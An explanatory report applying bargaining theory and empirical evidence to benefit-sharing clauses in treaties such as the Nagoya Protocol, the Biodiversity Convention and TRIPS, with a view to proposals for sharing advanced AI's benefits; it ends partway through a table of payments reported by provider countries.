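# Benefit-sharing in international agreements as a bargain: how the exchanges have worked, and what they imply for advanced AI

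## Benefit-sharing clauses and the idea of a bargain

Under Article 5 of the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty adopted in 2010, companies and laboratories that make something useful from another country's plants, animals or microbes must share the benefits with the country that provided the material, "in a fair and equitable way" and on "mutually agreed terms". The protocol also lists possible benefits. From that list, *Benefit Sharing* (Schroeder, 2019) picks out monetary benefits such as access fees for each sample, royalties and research funding, and non-monetary ones such as joint research, technology transfer and help in building up local institutions.

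A benefit-sharing clause in an international agreement requires or encourages some parties or users to share money, technology, products or know-how with others. The earliest reference to benefit-sharing is probably in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, according to Morgera's *The need for an international legal concept of fair and equitable benefit-sharing*. The declaration gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of scientific advancement. The idea took hold in the law of natural resources after the 1970s, when newly independent countries pressed for a "New International Economic Order". Benefit-sharing clauses now cover deep-seabed minerals, crop seeds, influenza viruses and, under a 2023 agreement, genetic material from the high seas. The best-known clauses are in the Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992, the parent treaty of the Nagoya Protocol. Under rules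 like the protocol's, which lawyers call "access and benefit-sharing", users of genetic material need permission and owe something in return. Recent proposals would extend benefit-sharing to advanced AI. Frontier AI states, the countries that host companies developing the most advanced general-purpose AI models, would share the benefits with countries that accept safety commitments.

One can read nearly all of these clauses as half of a bargain. In an exchange of access, one side lets the other use a resource it controls and receives benefits in return; the Nagoya Protocol is a clear case. In an exchange of restraint, one side gives up an activity in return for benefits. States that renounced nuclear weapons were promised civilian nuclear technology, and poorer countries received money for giving up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Some treaties contain both kinds of exchange. The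 Biodiversity Convention covers access to genetic material and also asks countries rich in species to conserve habitats they could otherwise turn into farmland.

### How a bargain divides the gains

The bargaining account starts from each party's outside option, which is what it can get without an agreement. Kibris (2008) describes how game theorists reduce a negotiation to the payoffs the parties could reach by agreeing and the payoffs they receive if they do not. A party will reject any deal that gives it less than its outside option.

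The surplus from a deal is *S* = *V* − *a* − *b* − *c*, where *V* is the value the deal creates, *a* and *b* are the values of the two parties' outside options, and *c* is the cost of making the deal. Terms that leave both sides better off exist only when *S* is positive. There are then many such terms, and settling on one can be the hardest part. According to *The biodiversity bargaining problem* (Gatti, Goeschl and colleagues, 2011), countries in global environmental talks have to agree on how to divide the surplus before they can realise it.

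Economists usually take an equal split as their benchmark. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that reasonable bargainers would choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over their outside options, *a* and *b*. If the parties can pay each other in money, and a unit of money is worth the same to both, their gains add up to a fixed sum, *S*. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so one side gets *a* + *S*/2 and the other gets *b* + *S*/2. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein reached much the same division with a model in which two equally patient parties trade offers and lose from delay. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) adds a third model that also gives an equal split, in which each side chooses how tough to be and toughness raises the risk that the talks collapse.

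Real negotiators don't have to agree on an equal split. Swanson and Groom (2012), in *Regulating Global Biodiversity*, replace the equal split with a variable share that represents bargaining power or a norm both sides accept, and they note that countries have used various norms in talks over rivers and fisheries. Still, they point to experiments in which people frequently reject offers far from 50:50, and to sharecropping contracts, which often divide the crop in half.

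In an invented example, a company can use a sample of a soil fungus to make a product worth 100, or it can earn 70 with a substitute. The country that holds the fungus has no other use for it, so its outside option is 0. Making the deal costs 10. The surplus is 100 − 70 − 0 − 10 = 20, and each side gets half. The table shows this result and two variations.

| What a substitute would earn the company | Surplus | Provider gets | Company gets |
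|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| 0 (no substitute) | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| 92 | −2 | 0 (no deal) | 92 (no deal) |

The fungus and the product are the same in all three rows. The provider's payment depends on how well the company could manage without the fungus, so a country whose resource is valuable but replaceable can expect a smaller payment. This gives providers a reason to band together. Suppose the substitute comes from a neighbouring country. If the two countries negotiate as one, the company's outside option falls from 70 to 0, and the countries have 45 to divide. Swanson and Groom suggest that the Group of Like-Minded Megadiverse Countries, an alliance of states rich in species, may be an attempt to gain bargaining strength in roughly this way.

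The exact figures depend on assumptions that often fail in real negotiations. The equal split treats the company's 70 as a starting point and adds half the surplus. But if the company can earn the 70 only by ending the talks for good, its threat to leave secures it only 70 of the 90 left after costs in a model of alternating offers, and the provider gets 20. The equal split also assumes that money is worth the same to both sides. In Rasmusen's model, the more risk-averse party ends up with less. Poverty can have a similar effect. If the provider values money by its square root, so that the first units matter most, Nash's solution gives it 6.7 instead of 10.

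Treaties sometimes fix the shares by rule. Under Article 20 of the Biodiversity Convention, developed countries pay the "agreed full incremental costs" of the measures that developing countries take to carry it out. A country that conserves a forest recovers its costs but is no better off than it would be without the deal. Gatti and colleagues call this an extreme-point contract, because the paying side keeps the whole surplus. Applied to the fungus, the same rule would give the provider 0 and the company 90. Swanson and Groom doubt that such arrangements can last.

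A party may also try to change the outside options. Nash showed in 1953 that threatening to make failure worse for the other side can raise one's own share, so long as the other side believes the threat. Swanson and Groom argue that countries with large forests can make such a threat believable because felling is irreversible, whereas rich countries cannot credibly threaten to destroy their own knowledge. They cite Cameroon, whose forestry minister asked in 2008 for US$1.6 million a year to keep 830,000 hectares of the Ngoyla-Mintom forest unlogged. No offers came, and in March 2009 the government began the process of granting logging concessions. By Swanson and Groom's rough calculation, the carbon in the forest was worth about twice as much as the concessions.

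### Why a deal can fail when both sides would gain

If that calculation is roughly right, Cameroon had a surplus to offer and no buyer. This is probably because a standing forest benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so each possible payer does best when somebody else pays. A bargain therefore needs a provider who can exclude those who do not pay.

This difficulty is acute for genetic material, because much of its value is information. Swanson and Groom compare it to a recipe, which a cook can learn without taking the cake. In 2012 they pointed out that the Biodiversity Convention recognises rights over the physical material but does not address the information in it, and they concluded that private negotiators in poorer countries had no basis for bargaining. The problem is now known as digital sequence information, which means genetic sequence data that is held in databases and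 can be used without the physical sample. If the sequence of the fungus is online and serves the company just as well, the company's outside option is 100. The surplus is then −10, so the provider gets nothing.

The cost of making a deal can also prevent it. In the original example, any cost above 30 would leave no surplus. Some agreements therefore use a standard material transfer agreement, a fixed contract that every recipient of a sample accepts, instead of negotiating each case. If this cuts the cost from 10 to 2, the surplus rises from 20 to 28 and each side gains 4 more. One contract can also cover many samples. If two samples each compete with a substitute worth 92, a deal for either one gains only 8, which is less than the 10 it costs to negotiate. A single contract for both, at a total cost of 10, leaves a surplus of 6. The drawback is that nobody can adjust the terms for a sample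 that turns out to be extremely valuable.

A company may learn what a sample is worth only years after receiving it, by which time the provider has nothing but a promise of payment. The delay can also create a commitment problem, in which a deal that would help both sides fails because one side cannot make its promise believable. A provider that expects no money once the fungus has left the country will refuse the deal, and neither side gets any share of the surplus of 20. The promise is more believable if the company would lose something by breaking it, such as access to later samples.

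One remedy is to provide benefits only as long as the other side does its part. The Biodiversity Convention includes a condition like this that favours developing countries: how far they carry out their commitments "will depend on" how far developed countries carry out theirs. The link is weak in the other direction. Swanson and Groom observe that incremental-cost payments do not vary with the amount of habitat that the recipient keeps.

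A payment may change nothing even if both sides honour the agreement. The difference a clause makes, compared with what would have happened without it, is called its additionality. A payment to protect a forest that nobody planned to cut down has no additionality.

When money alone won't secure an agreement, negotiators can link one issue to another. A government whose voters would never accept a cash transfer may be willing to supply technology, and a country that sees little gain in conservation may agree to it as part of a package. In Swanson and Groom's model, the South supplies genetic material to the North and receives improved seed in return. But they caution that improved seed makes intensive farming more profitable, which gives the South a reason to clear the land that the North wants it to keep. They also have doubts about using one payment for two aims. REDD+, a United Nations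 climate programme, pays countries to avoid deforestation because forests store carbon, but a plantation of a single tree species can store carbon while reducing biodiversity.

### Fairness, partnership and common ownership

Many writers on benefit-sharing do not start from leverage. Schroeder distinguishes fairness-in-exchange, under which those who contribute to a result should share in it, from distributive fairness, under which people have a claim on the benefits of science whether or not they took part. The Biodiversity Convention, the Nagoya Protocol and the World Health Organization's framework for pandemic influenza viruses all fall under fairness-in-exchange in this scheme. They also look much like bargains, and Schroeder repeats a nickname for the Convention, the "Grand Bargain".

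The two readings judge the fungus example differently. The provider contributed the same thing whether there was a substitute worth 70 or none, so fairness to contributors gives no reason to pay 10 in the first case and 45 in the second. A bargaining theorist would find the lower price unremarkable. Someone concerned with fairness might see exploitation, which Schroeder, following the philosopher Robert Mayer, understands as a wrongful gain made by failing to benefit another as fairness requires. Millum argues that a transaction can raise ethical concerns even when all parties agree to it and expect to benefit, and mentions the case of Indonesia. In 2007 Indonesia complained that it supplied avian influenza samples for vaccine development while the vaccines stayed in richer countries, and it refused to continue cooperating. The complaint was about fairness, but a bargainer would also have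 withheld the samples, so the episode fits both readings.

A better test is whether benefits reach people who have nothing left to withhold, such as patients who have finished a clinical trial. In 2000 the World Medical Association added a passage to the Declaration of Helsinki, its ethical guidance for medical research, saying that every participant should have access afterwards to the best treatment the study identified. The 2008 version also entitled patients to share any benefits that resulted. Schroeder reports very few success stories, if any, and the 2013 version dropped the words about sharing benefits. It called for sponsors, researchers and governments to arrange access for participants who still needed the treatment. The drug company Roche is an exception, having published a policy in 2013 of continuing to supply participants after its trials, subject to four exemptions. On the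 whole, fairness seems to have influenced what the declaration promised more than what patients received. However, the declaration is not a treaty, so it is only weak evidence about how states behave.

Morgera argues for a distinct legal concept of benefit-sharing, which derives from equity and goes "beyond a mere logic of exchange". In this sense of benefit-sharing, states and others build a partnership through dialogue, working out together what the benefits are and who should have them, with an emphasis on the vulnerable. Under the theory of equity that Morgera draws on, no party may treat its own claim as automatically prevailing, even a claim based on national sovereignty. This differs from an exchange of access, where a provider's leverage comes from its sovereign control over the resource.

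If Morgera's concept describes what states are doing, benefits should reach some people who gave nothing in return, and the parties should keep making decisions jointly after they sign. The Plant Treaty, a 2001 agreement on crop seeds, gives some support to the first expectation, because it directs benefits to farmers in all countries, particularly developing ones, whether or not they contributed seed. A defender of the bargain reading could answer that governments negotiated as blocs and then chose how to spend the proceeds. Joint decision-making is harder to find in the Nagoya Protocol, which leaves the terms to private contracts, and Morgera worries about contractual freedom between parties of such unequal strength. Morgera also places the concept between settled doctrine and aspiration, and knows of no case in which benefit-sharing has become "satisfactorily operational". The concept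 is probably more useful for judging clauses than for forecasting what states will agree to.

Another reading holds that the resource belonged to everybody in the first place. *Der ursprüngliche Gemeinbesitz an der Erde* (Weiler 2023) examines the idea that the earth was originally owned in common. Early modern thinkers developed this idea, and it is still used to argue both for and against property in natural resources. The closest legal concept is the "common heritage of mankind", a status that treaties give to the Moon and to the minerals of the deep seabed. No state may appropriate such resources, and the benefits are for humankind as a whole, with particular regard to developing countries. The ethics committee of HUGO, the international organisation of human-genome scientists, reasoned similarly in 2000. It recommended that all humanity share in the benefits of genetic research, and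 that companies devote a percentage of their annual net profit, for example 1 to 3 per cent, to health care infrastructure or humanitarian work.

On this view, a landlocked country without mining ships or technology has as good a claim to seabed revenue as any other country. The bargaining account predicts that it will receive little unless someone needs its consent.

Common ownership can also mean that nobody pays. Schroeder recounts that before the Biodiversity Convention, people described genetic resources as a common heritage, and in practice whoever got to them first could use them. The Indian writer Vandana Shiva objected that industrial countries wanted to keep free access to the South's genetic diversity while their own companies' plant varieties remained proprietary. To address this, the Convention placed genetic resources under the sovereignty of states. Each country could then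 refuse access to its resources, which it had to be able to do before it could trade that access for benefits.

Morgera's article reported fragmented but growing evidence that benefit-sharing rarely achieves its stated objectives and may work against them. Morgera's 2024 book, *Fair and Equitable Benefit-Sharing in International Law*, goes further, saying that in practice benefit-sharing "actually ends up entrenching or worsening inequitable relationships", with little or no benefit for the environment. The main cause is unequal power. Vulnerable groups lose control over a resource, and the burdens on them are left out of the discussion. Training and technology can help a country earn more later, but they can also leave it dependent on ready-made solutions or open to pressure from donors. Some of this is to be expected on the bargaining account, since the words "fair and equitable" do not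 by themselves improve a weak party's outside option. Some of the studies behind the warning concern arrangements within countries, such as conservation projects and the use of coastal resources. These are less direct evidence about treaties, although Morgera sees the same dynamics in negotiations between states.

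## What evidence would show that such a bargain works

A benefit-sharing clause can succeed in one respect and fail in another. A treaty may attract nearly every country but deliver nothing to them, or it may deliver training that the donor would have paid for anyway. Judging whether a clause works as a bargain therefore means answering five questions, each of which needs its own data.

| Question | Data needed |
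|---|---|
| Participation: did the clause bring in parties that would have stayed out? | Membership of similar agreements with and without the clause, or of one agreement before and after it gained the clause |
| Delivery: did the promised benefits arrive? | Dated records of what recipients got, including training, technology and products as well as money |
| Conditionality: did the benefits depend on what the other side gave? | Records of both sides' performance, including cases where one side fell short |
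| Additionality: would the benefits have arrived anyway? | Benefits to comparable countries or resources that the clause does not cover |
| Net gain: did the gains exceed the cost of running the system? | The cost of negotiating, administering and complying, and the value of projects that people gave up |

It is especially hard to tell from a payment record whether payments depend on compliance. Payments continue both when the threat to stop them keeps everyone to the terms and when the payer does not intend to enforce the terms at all. Only cases in which a party failed to meet the terms can show which is true.

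A bargain can produce a net loss even when both sides keep their word, because a permit office may cost more to run than the two sides gain from the deals it approves.

### Promises, pledges and self-reporting

Treaty texts and spending pledges record what governments promised, but they aren't evidence that anything arrived. Governments' own reports are better evidence, and one trade agreement has produced enough of them to check.

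The TRIPS agreement, in force since 1995, requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect patents and other intellectual property. Developing countries see technology transfer as part of what they get in return. Article 66.2 obliges developed members to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries (LDCs), a group of very poor countries designated by the United Nations. Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, read all 56 reports that governments submitted on this obligation between 1999 and 2007.

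The reports described 292 programmes, of which only 90 specifically targeted least developed countries in the WTO. Of those 90, 64 involved technology transfer, even when defined broadly to include scholarships and technical training, so 22 per cent of all the programmes fitted the obligation. Ireland reported that it was not involved in technology transfer, but argued that its aid for basic needs helped countries to take advantage of other states' efforts. Governments had good reason to list anything that might count, so 64 is probably near the maximum number of qualifying programmes for the countries that reported.

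Moon could not work out what the programmes were worth. Governments gave funding figures for only half of them, and often the figure covered an entire aid budget. In 2005 the European Union reported that €3.9 billion was available for private investment through its investment bank, but did not say how much would go to technology projects in the poorest countries. Benefits other than money are even harder to add up, because a scholarship, a blueprint and a machine have no common unit. Only five of the 22 reporting parties defined technology transfer.

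Moon's figures also allow a rough test of whether the TRIPS clause produced additional transfers. At the time, 32 of the least developed countries were WTO members and 18 were not. About 16 per cent of the programmes, or some 47, targeted non-members. That is 2.6 programmes for each non-member and 2.8 for each member, so countries with no obligations under TRIPS attracted programmes at almost the same rate as those with them. The comparison is crude because it ignores the size of the programmes, some of which served several countries, and because ten of the 18 non-members were negotiating to join. Still, if the clause had been driving the transfers, the gap should have been wider.

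*Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (Moon, 2011) updated the analysis and again found little evidence of significant incentives beyond business as usual. The agreement provides for a review of how it is working, but WTO members have never carried out that review, according to *Towards a Development Oriented TRIPS Review Under Article 71.1* (2026).

Self-reporting also has critics in global health. The main monitoring tool under the International Health Regulations is an annual report in which each state assesses itself. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that critics routinely question the reliability of these reports because states can manipulate them. Outside evaluations are voluntary.

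### The missing comparison

Even accurate reports would not show what would have happened without the clause. Countries choose which treaties to join, and they may choose those that require little beyond what they were already doing. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on why countries ratify environmental treaties, notes that members rarely break these agreements, but that it is often unclear whether the agreements require deeper cuts in pollution than countries would have made on their own.

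Negotiators also choose which treaties get a benefit-sharing clause, so comparing treaties with and without money can understate or overstate its effect. If negotiators offer money mainly where agreement is difficult, a treaty with money may end up with only average membership, even though it would have had far fewer members without the money. Now suppose a treaty on a worldwide problem would attract 150 countries and a treaty on a rare habitat would attract 30, with or without money. If negotiators include money only in the worldwide treaty, money will appear to multiply membership by five.

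### Assistance and membership in 211 treaties

Participation is the easiest of the five to study, because ratification, the step that makes a treaty legally binding on a country, leaves a public record. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) tested the common assumption that demanding treaties attract fewer members. It covered 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, which had each been ratified by between 1 and 180 countries by 2006.

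The researchers read the treaties and coded whether each had features such as numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement, procedures for settling disputes, and a secretariat. They recorded financial or technical assistance in two variables, one for assistance open to all members and one for assistance reserved for developing countries. They also controlled for the subject of the treaty and for whether it dealt with a global public good, such as a stable climate, which benefits countries whether or not they join.

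Their model, a negative binomial regression, suits counts that vary widely. It takes the form

expected ratifications = years open × exp(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …),

where each *x* is 1 if the treaty has a feature and 0 if it does not. A feature with coefficient *b* therefore multiplies the expected number of ratifications by exp(*b*). For assistance to developing countries *b* is 2.012, and exp(2.012) is about 7.5, an increase of 648 per cent.

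| Treaty feature | Change in expected ratifications | Statistically significant at 5 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Specific targets | −30% | Yes |
| Own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

On these figures, governments avoid numerical targets but not monitoring or enforcement. But Bernauer and colleagues could not rule out that enforcement in most environmental treaties is too weak to deter anyone.

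The estimate for developing-country assistance is too large to take literally. It implies that assistance would raise a treaty's membership from 30, which is about average, to 224, which is more than the number of countries in the world. For the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, the model predicts 145 ratifications, and the coefficient implies only about 19 without assistance.

The estimate is also imprecise, as its standard error gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4.6 to 12 times. The result depends on which other features the model includes. Bernauer's earlier version of the study, *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, added voting rules and regular meetings and divided dispute settlement into three types. With these changes, the increase was 446 per cent and the effect of specific targets was no longer significant. Only 25 of the 215 treaties coded for that version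 reserved assistance for developing countries, so a few very popular treaties could strongly affect the result. The group's data are online as the *Dataset on Depth vs. Participation* (2013), so anyone can try other specifications.

A more basic problem is that the number of countries negotiating a treaty may affect what goes into it. Bernauer and colleagues concede that treaties needing many rich and poor members are probably the most likely to offer assistance. To remove this bias, they would need an instrument for each of the eight treaty features, meaning something that changes whether a treaty has the feature but has no other influence on membership. They considered it impossible to find all eight.

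It is somewhat reassuring that the main results hold in separate analyses of rich and poor countries, large and small ones, and democracies and autocracies. The effect of assistance is also stronger among the poorest countries, as one would expect if the money mattered. But poor countries might also join treaties that offer assistance because of their subject. The convention on desertification, for example, offers assistance to developing countries and deals with a problem that many of them would want to address anyway.

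The result for secretariats is another reason for caution. Bernauer and colleagues expected treaties with a secretariat to attract more members but found the opposite, and they suggested this may be because ambitious treaties are more likely to have one. If such differences between treaties can make a helpful feature look harmful, they can also make assistance look more effective than it is.

Treaties without assistance may also be a poor comparison group. Bellelli and colleagues criticise other large studies for assuming that every country could ratify every agreement. Bernauer and colleagues meant to include only treaties open to all countries, yet one of their coding examples is a European convention on transporting animals. Few countries can join a treaty of this kind, and its members have little reason to offer aid to developing countries. If the sample contains many such treaties, treaties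 without assistance will look unpopular because many of them were open to only a few countries.

### Later work on the same question

Spilker and Koubi (2016) dealt with some of these problems in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*. They paired each of 220 environmental treaties with every country that could have joined it, and recorded whether the country joined in each year from 1950 to 2000, which gave 538,036 observations. This let them account for each country's wealth, political system and pollution, and for how many other countries had already joined.

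Assistance open to all members raised the odds that a country would ratify in a given year by about 35 per cent, and assistance reserved for developing countries raised them by about 73 per cent. These effects are much smaller than the sevenfold increase. Because ratification is rare, with fewer than 1 in 100 of these observations recording one, a 73 per cent rise in the yearly odds can raise total membership by at most about 73 per cent if other countries' decisions stay the same. Those decisions may change, because countries tend to follow their neighbours. If assistance brings in early members and others follow, the model attributes the later ratifications to the neighbours' example and not to the assistance.

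Spilker and Koubi used the treaty coding from Bernauer and colleagues' earlier project, so their results do not independently confirm its findings. The two studies also partly disagree. Spilker and Koubi class a treaty as "hard" if it has at least two of three features: specific targets, monitoring or enforcement, and dispute settlement. They found that hard treaties had almost 24 per cent lower odds of ratification, whereas Bernauer and colleagues had found that dispute settlement attracts members and that monitoring makes no clear difference.

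Some of the effect credited to assistance may come from other concessions. Castro (2013) points out that environmental agreements often give poorer countries weaker obligations or later deadlines as well as aid, and that such preferential treatment may be a precondition for their joining. Weaker obligations could explain why many countries join a treaty that is demanding on paper. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, cites a theoretical argument that the conflict between deep commitments and wide membership disappears when members can set their policies at different levels. Spilker and Koubi tested whether differences in countries' obligations explained their results and found that they did not. Neither group included a variable for trade restrictions against non-members, which the Montreal Protocol also has.

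Bellelli and colleagues report further evidence that countries are more likely to ratify treaties with a fund, which they note agrees with game-theoretical models in which side payments enlarge coalitions. However, they describe the research on treaty design as patchy. Although none of this work measures whether the money arrived, assistance probably brings in some countries that would otherwise stay out. The yearly estimates are a more believable guide to the size of this effect than the sevenfold figure.

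A long list of members does not show that a treaty achieves its purpose. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise a systematic review which found that treaties mostly failed to produce their intended results, except in trade and finance. They suggest that enforcement could make other kinds of treaty more effective. A government can offer money to attract members, but it may need other tools to change what those members do.

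### Closer comparisons

One alternative is to follow a single agreement before and after a rule change. This avoids comparing treaties on different subjects, such as climate and whaling, but other things change at the same time. In work discussed by Bellelli and colleagues, Aichele and Felbermayr studied the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, by comparing exports in 1999–2003 with exports in 2004–2007. They estimated that committing to emission targets reduced countries' exports by about 10 per cent, using similar countries without targets as a comparison. But Chinese exports grew from $250 billion to $1,250 billion between 2001 and 2007, as industry shifted towards developing countries for many reasons besides Kyoto. Bellelli and colleagues suspect that such trends inflated the estimate.

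Expectations can also distort this kind of study. If governments know that negotiators are working on a fund, some may wait to join until it exists. Membership will then jump when the fund is created, partly because countries that would have joined earlier had waited for it.

Researchers can also compare resources that a rule covers with resources that it does not. For example, *Implementation of the Nagoya Protocol in Livestock Sector* describes how established alliances in the breeding industry handle international commercial breeds outside the protocol's procedures. One could compare the exchange of these breeds with the exchange of native animals that need permits. This comparison is imperfect because the commercial breeds already had an organised international market. Users may also switch from covered to uncovered material, and a study that counts both the fall in one and the rise in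 the other will exaggerate how much the rule reduced exchange.

Negotiation records can help show why governments joined. If a delegation drops its objections soon after a benefit-sharing clause enters the draft, the clause probably mattered. Statements alone are weaker evidence, because a government that intends to join anyway can still get more money by appearing ready to refuse. This weakens the inference that Bernauer and colleagues drew from the Copenhagen climate talks, which they took as a sign that developing countries would not commit to more without strong assistance. A demand is more convincing when a government accepts some harm to itself to press it, as Indonesia did when it refused to supply influenza samples in 2007.

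Surveys can collect evidence from people who use the material, but only from those who reply. *Responsible Research and Innovation Framework, the Nagoya Protocol* reports on a 64-question survey of Ocean4Biotech, a network of marine biotechnology researchers and practitioners. Of its 130 members, 42 responded, and 71 per cent of those worked at universities. People with strong views or bad experiences may be more likely to finish such a long questionnaire. The respondents were also users of the material, so their answers cannot establish what provider countries received.

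Unlike surveys, databases of permits and contracts don't depend on who chooses to respond. Under the Nagoya Protocol, public certificates record that a country has granted access. One Kenyan certificate covered blood and a feather from each of 600 vulturine guinea fowl, but the recipient's name was confidential, so an outsider could not tell whether a foreign user was involved. A certificate is evidence of permission, but any payments depend on a private contract.

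The burdens of benefit-sharing are the least documented part of the evidence. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* warns that laboratories working on foot-and-mouth disease may spend significant time and money agreeing terms for projects with limited benefits, and that scientists in provider countries may lose chances to collaborate. Measuring the first burden would require data on staff time. The second is harder to measure because projects that never start leave no contracts or payments to count.

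## Genetic resources: the Biodiversity Convention, the Nagoya Protocol and the Cali Fund

Governments have traded access to genetic material for benefits since the early 1990s, but they published little about what they received until the first half of 2026, when about a hundred governments published national reports on the Nagoya Protocol. Together they reported a little over $50 million in payments, most of it since the protocol entered into force in 2014. Lawyers who advise large companies say that following the rules can cost a single company several million dollars a year.

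### The exchange of 1992

The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) opened for signature in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. It was a bargain between species-rich countries, mostly in the tropics, where foreign researchers had long collected plants and microbes for free, and countries with the laboratories, patents and capital to turn such material into drugs and seeds.

Under Article 15, each state decides who may have access to its genetic resources, but must try to make access easier for environmentally sound uses. In return, states agreed to take measures to share research results and commercial benefits with the country providing the material. Article 16 adds access to technology, on terms that respect patents, and in Article 20 developed countries promised new funding. Provider countries gained a recognised right to charge for access, and industrial countries kept a way to obtain the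 material and the patents on what they made from it.

A provider country was still in a weak position once a sample had left, because its laws did not apply abroad and the authorities in a company's home country had no clear duty to ask where the sample came from. Negotiators wrote the Nagoya Protocol partly so that countries where companies do their research would check that the companies had obtained foreign material legally. The United States has never ratified the Convention and is bound by neither treaty, although American companies must follow the law of the countries where they collect.

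The CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026) counts 142 parties to the protocol in March 2026, or 72 per cent of the Convention's members, up from 105 in February 2018. In Africa 49 of 54 members have joined, compared with 18 of 29 in the group of western European and other mostly rich states. This gap makes sense if providers expect to gain more than users, but something else must also affect who joins. Latin America and the Caribbean includes some of the most species-rich countries in the world, yet only 20 of its 33 members have joined, about the same share as in the rich group.

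### From consent to checkpoint

A company that wants a plant sample from a country that fully applies the protocol must complete five steps. It first asks a government office, the competent national authority, for prior informed consent, explaining what it wants and why. The authority can refuse. Malaysia's law lists the permitted grounds for refusal, which include food security, environmental impact and failure to share benefits.

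Seventy-four parties reported that they require consent, 38 of them only in some cases. Another 21 reported that they do not require it, and more than half of those belong to the Western European and Others Group. So in practice, the procedure mostly governs material from poorer countries.

Many countries also make exceptions, some of them for non-commercial research or for material that a collection acquired before the Convention took effect. France exempts species that laboratories commonly use as models, and Costa Rica exempts collections of uncertain origin from before April 2007. These exceptions spare researchers paperwork, but they also improve a company's outside option, since it may find what it needs in a botanical garden or a culture collection without owing anything.

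Once the provider country consents, it and the user agree a contract, which the protocol calls mutually agreed terms. The CBD Secretariat describes an Ethiopian contract with an upfront payment of $50,000, a further $2,000 a year and 3.5 per cent of net profits. The upfront payment protects Ethiopia against the commitment problem, because it does not depend on what the user does years later. The royalty gives Ethiopia a share if the material proves valuable, but it depends on the user's own accounts, and a company can reduce its net profit on paper by charging other costs to the product.

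Suppose, as an invented example, that one sample in 200 leads to a product that earns net profits of $20 million a year for ten years. The royalty on a successful sample would be $7 million, or an average of $35,000 across all 200 samples. The fixed payments over ten years come to $70,000. Under these assumptions, a provider would get two thirds of its expected income from the fixed payments, and 199 times out of 200 it would get nothing else. The 3.5 per cent royalty is not comparable with an equal split, because net profit on a successful product leaves out the cost of the failures and what the company could have earned from a substitute.

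The next step is the permit, which countries handle in different ways. In Cameroon, consent is valid for a year, during which the applicant negotiates terms with whoever holds the resource. Once they agree on terms, the applicant can get a permit. Peru issues a resolution that authorises access and signs a separate contract, while in Malta the contract itself serves as the permit. Palau's law requires every contract to contain fourteen elements, including limits on the field of use and rules on liability. Such lists keep inexperienced negotiators from forgetting something important, but they also leave less to bargain over.

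The government then enters the permit in an online register, the Access and Benefit-sharing Clearing-House. This turns it into an internationally recognised certificate of compliance, like the Kenyan certificate for guinea fowl samples.

The final step takes place where the company uses the material. A checkpoint, which may be a patent office, a research agency or a body that approves products for sale, asks the user for information about the source. The European Union collects declarations from researchers during their research and from companies at the final stage of product development. The checkpoint can then send a notice, called a communiqué, to the country that gave consent. In principle, this is how a provider learns that a sample it supplied years ago is about to become a product, and that a royalty may soon be due.

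Few countries have the whole chain working, as the following counts from the CBD Secretariat show.

| What parties reported | Number of parties, out of 142 |
|---|---|
| Some law, policy or administrative measure on access and benefit-sharing | 110 |
| A competent national authority | 105 |
| At least one checkpoint | 65 |
| At least one permit issued | 64 |
| A checkpoint that has received information from users | 33 |
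| Checkpoint information published in the Clearing-House | 15 |

Even these figures may make the system look better than it is. Governments assessed themselves and used different standards when choosing between "yes" and "yes, to some extent", and some counted ordinary export permits. But 46 parties had not sent a report by March 2026, so the analysis may miss some of what they do.

Countries seldom detect breaches. Of the 78 parties with measures to check that users obtained foreign material legally, 59 had never dealt with a case of non-compliance. Germany imposed fines in two cases, and in others the users obtained the missing documents afterwards. The United Kingdom sent 12 advisory letters. It is more likely that most countries cannot detect breaches than that nearly everyone complies, since checkpoints in only 33 countries have received any information from users.

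Provider countries sometimes contribute to the problem. German officials wrote to several of them to ask whether their rules covered a particular use. Some replied helpfully, but others did not answer, and Germany had to drop those proceedings even though a violation may have occurred. Governments told the CBD Secretariat that they lack staff and money, and that the work can require specialists in biodiversity law, genetics and contract negotiation, whom a small environment ministry may not have. This shortage probably also hurts them when they negotiate with a company that has such specialists.

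A provider can also punish a breach directly. Ethiopia and the Dominican Republic reported cancelling contracts when users broke the terms, and Kiribati bans offending researchers from future work in the country. These penalties make benefits conditional on compliance, as they should be under the bargaining account. They matter more to a university team that returns every year than to a company that already has the only sample it needs.

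### What providers have received

Twenty-eight parties told the CBD Secretariat that they had received monetary benefits, and 23 reported amounts, totaling about $53 million. India reported the most, at $34.6 million, followed by Costa Rica with $5.3 million and South Africa with $4.6 million. According to the analysis, the total may include double counting, and countries reported on different periods.

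Van Vooren and Gevrenova, lawyers at Covington & Burling, made their own count from 103 national reports and reached a similar total of about $54 million for 22 countries. This includes some $4 million for traditional knowledge about genetic resources. Their count also shows how much the reporting periods differ.

| Country | Total reported | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $35.1 million | about 8 years | $4.2 million |
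| Costa Rica | $5.3 million | about 7 years | $742,000 |
| South Africa | $4.6 million | nearly 8 years | $600,000 |
| Indonesia | $2.4 million | about 7 years | $340,000 |
| Brazil | $2.0 million | about 25 years | $80,000 |

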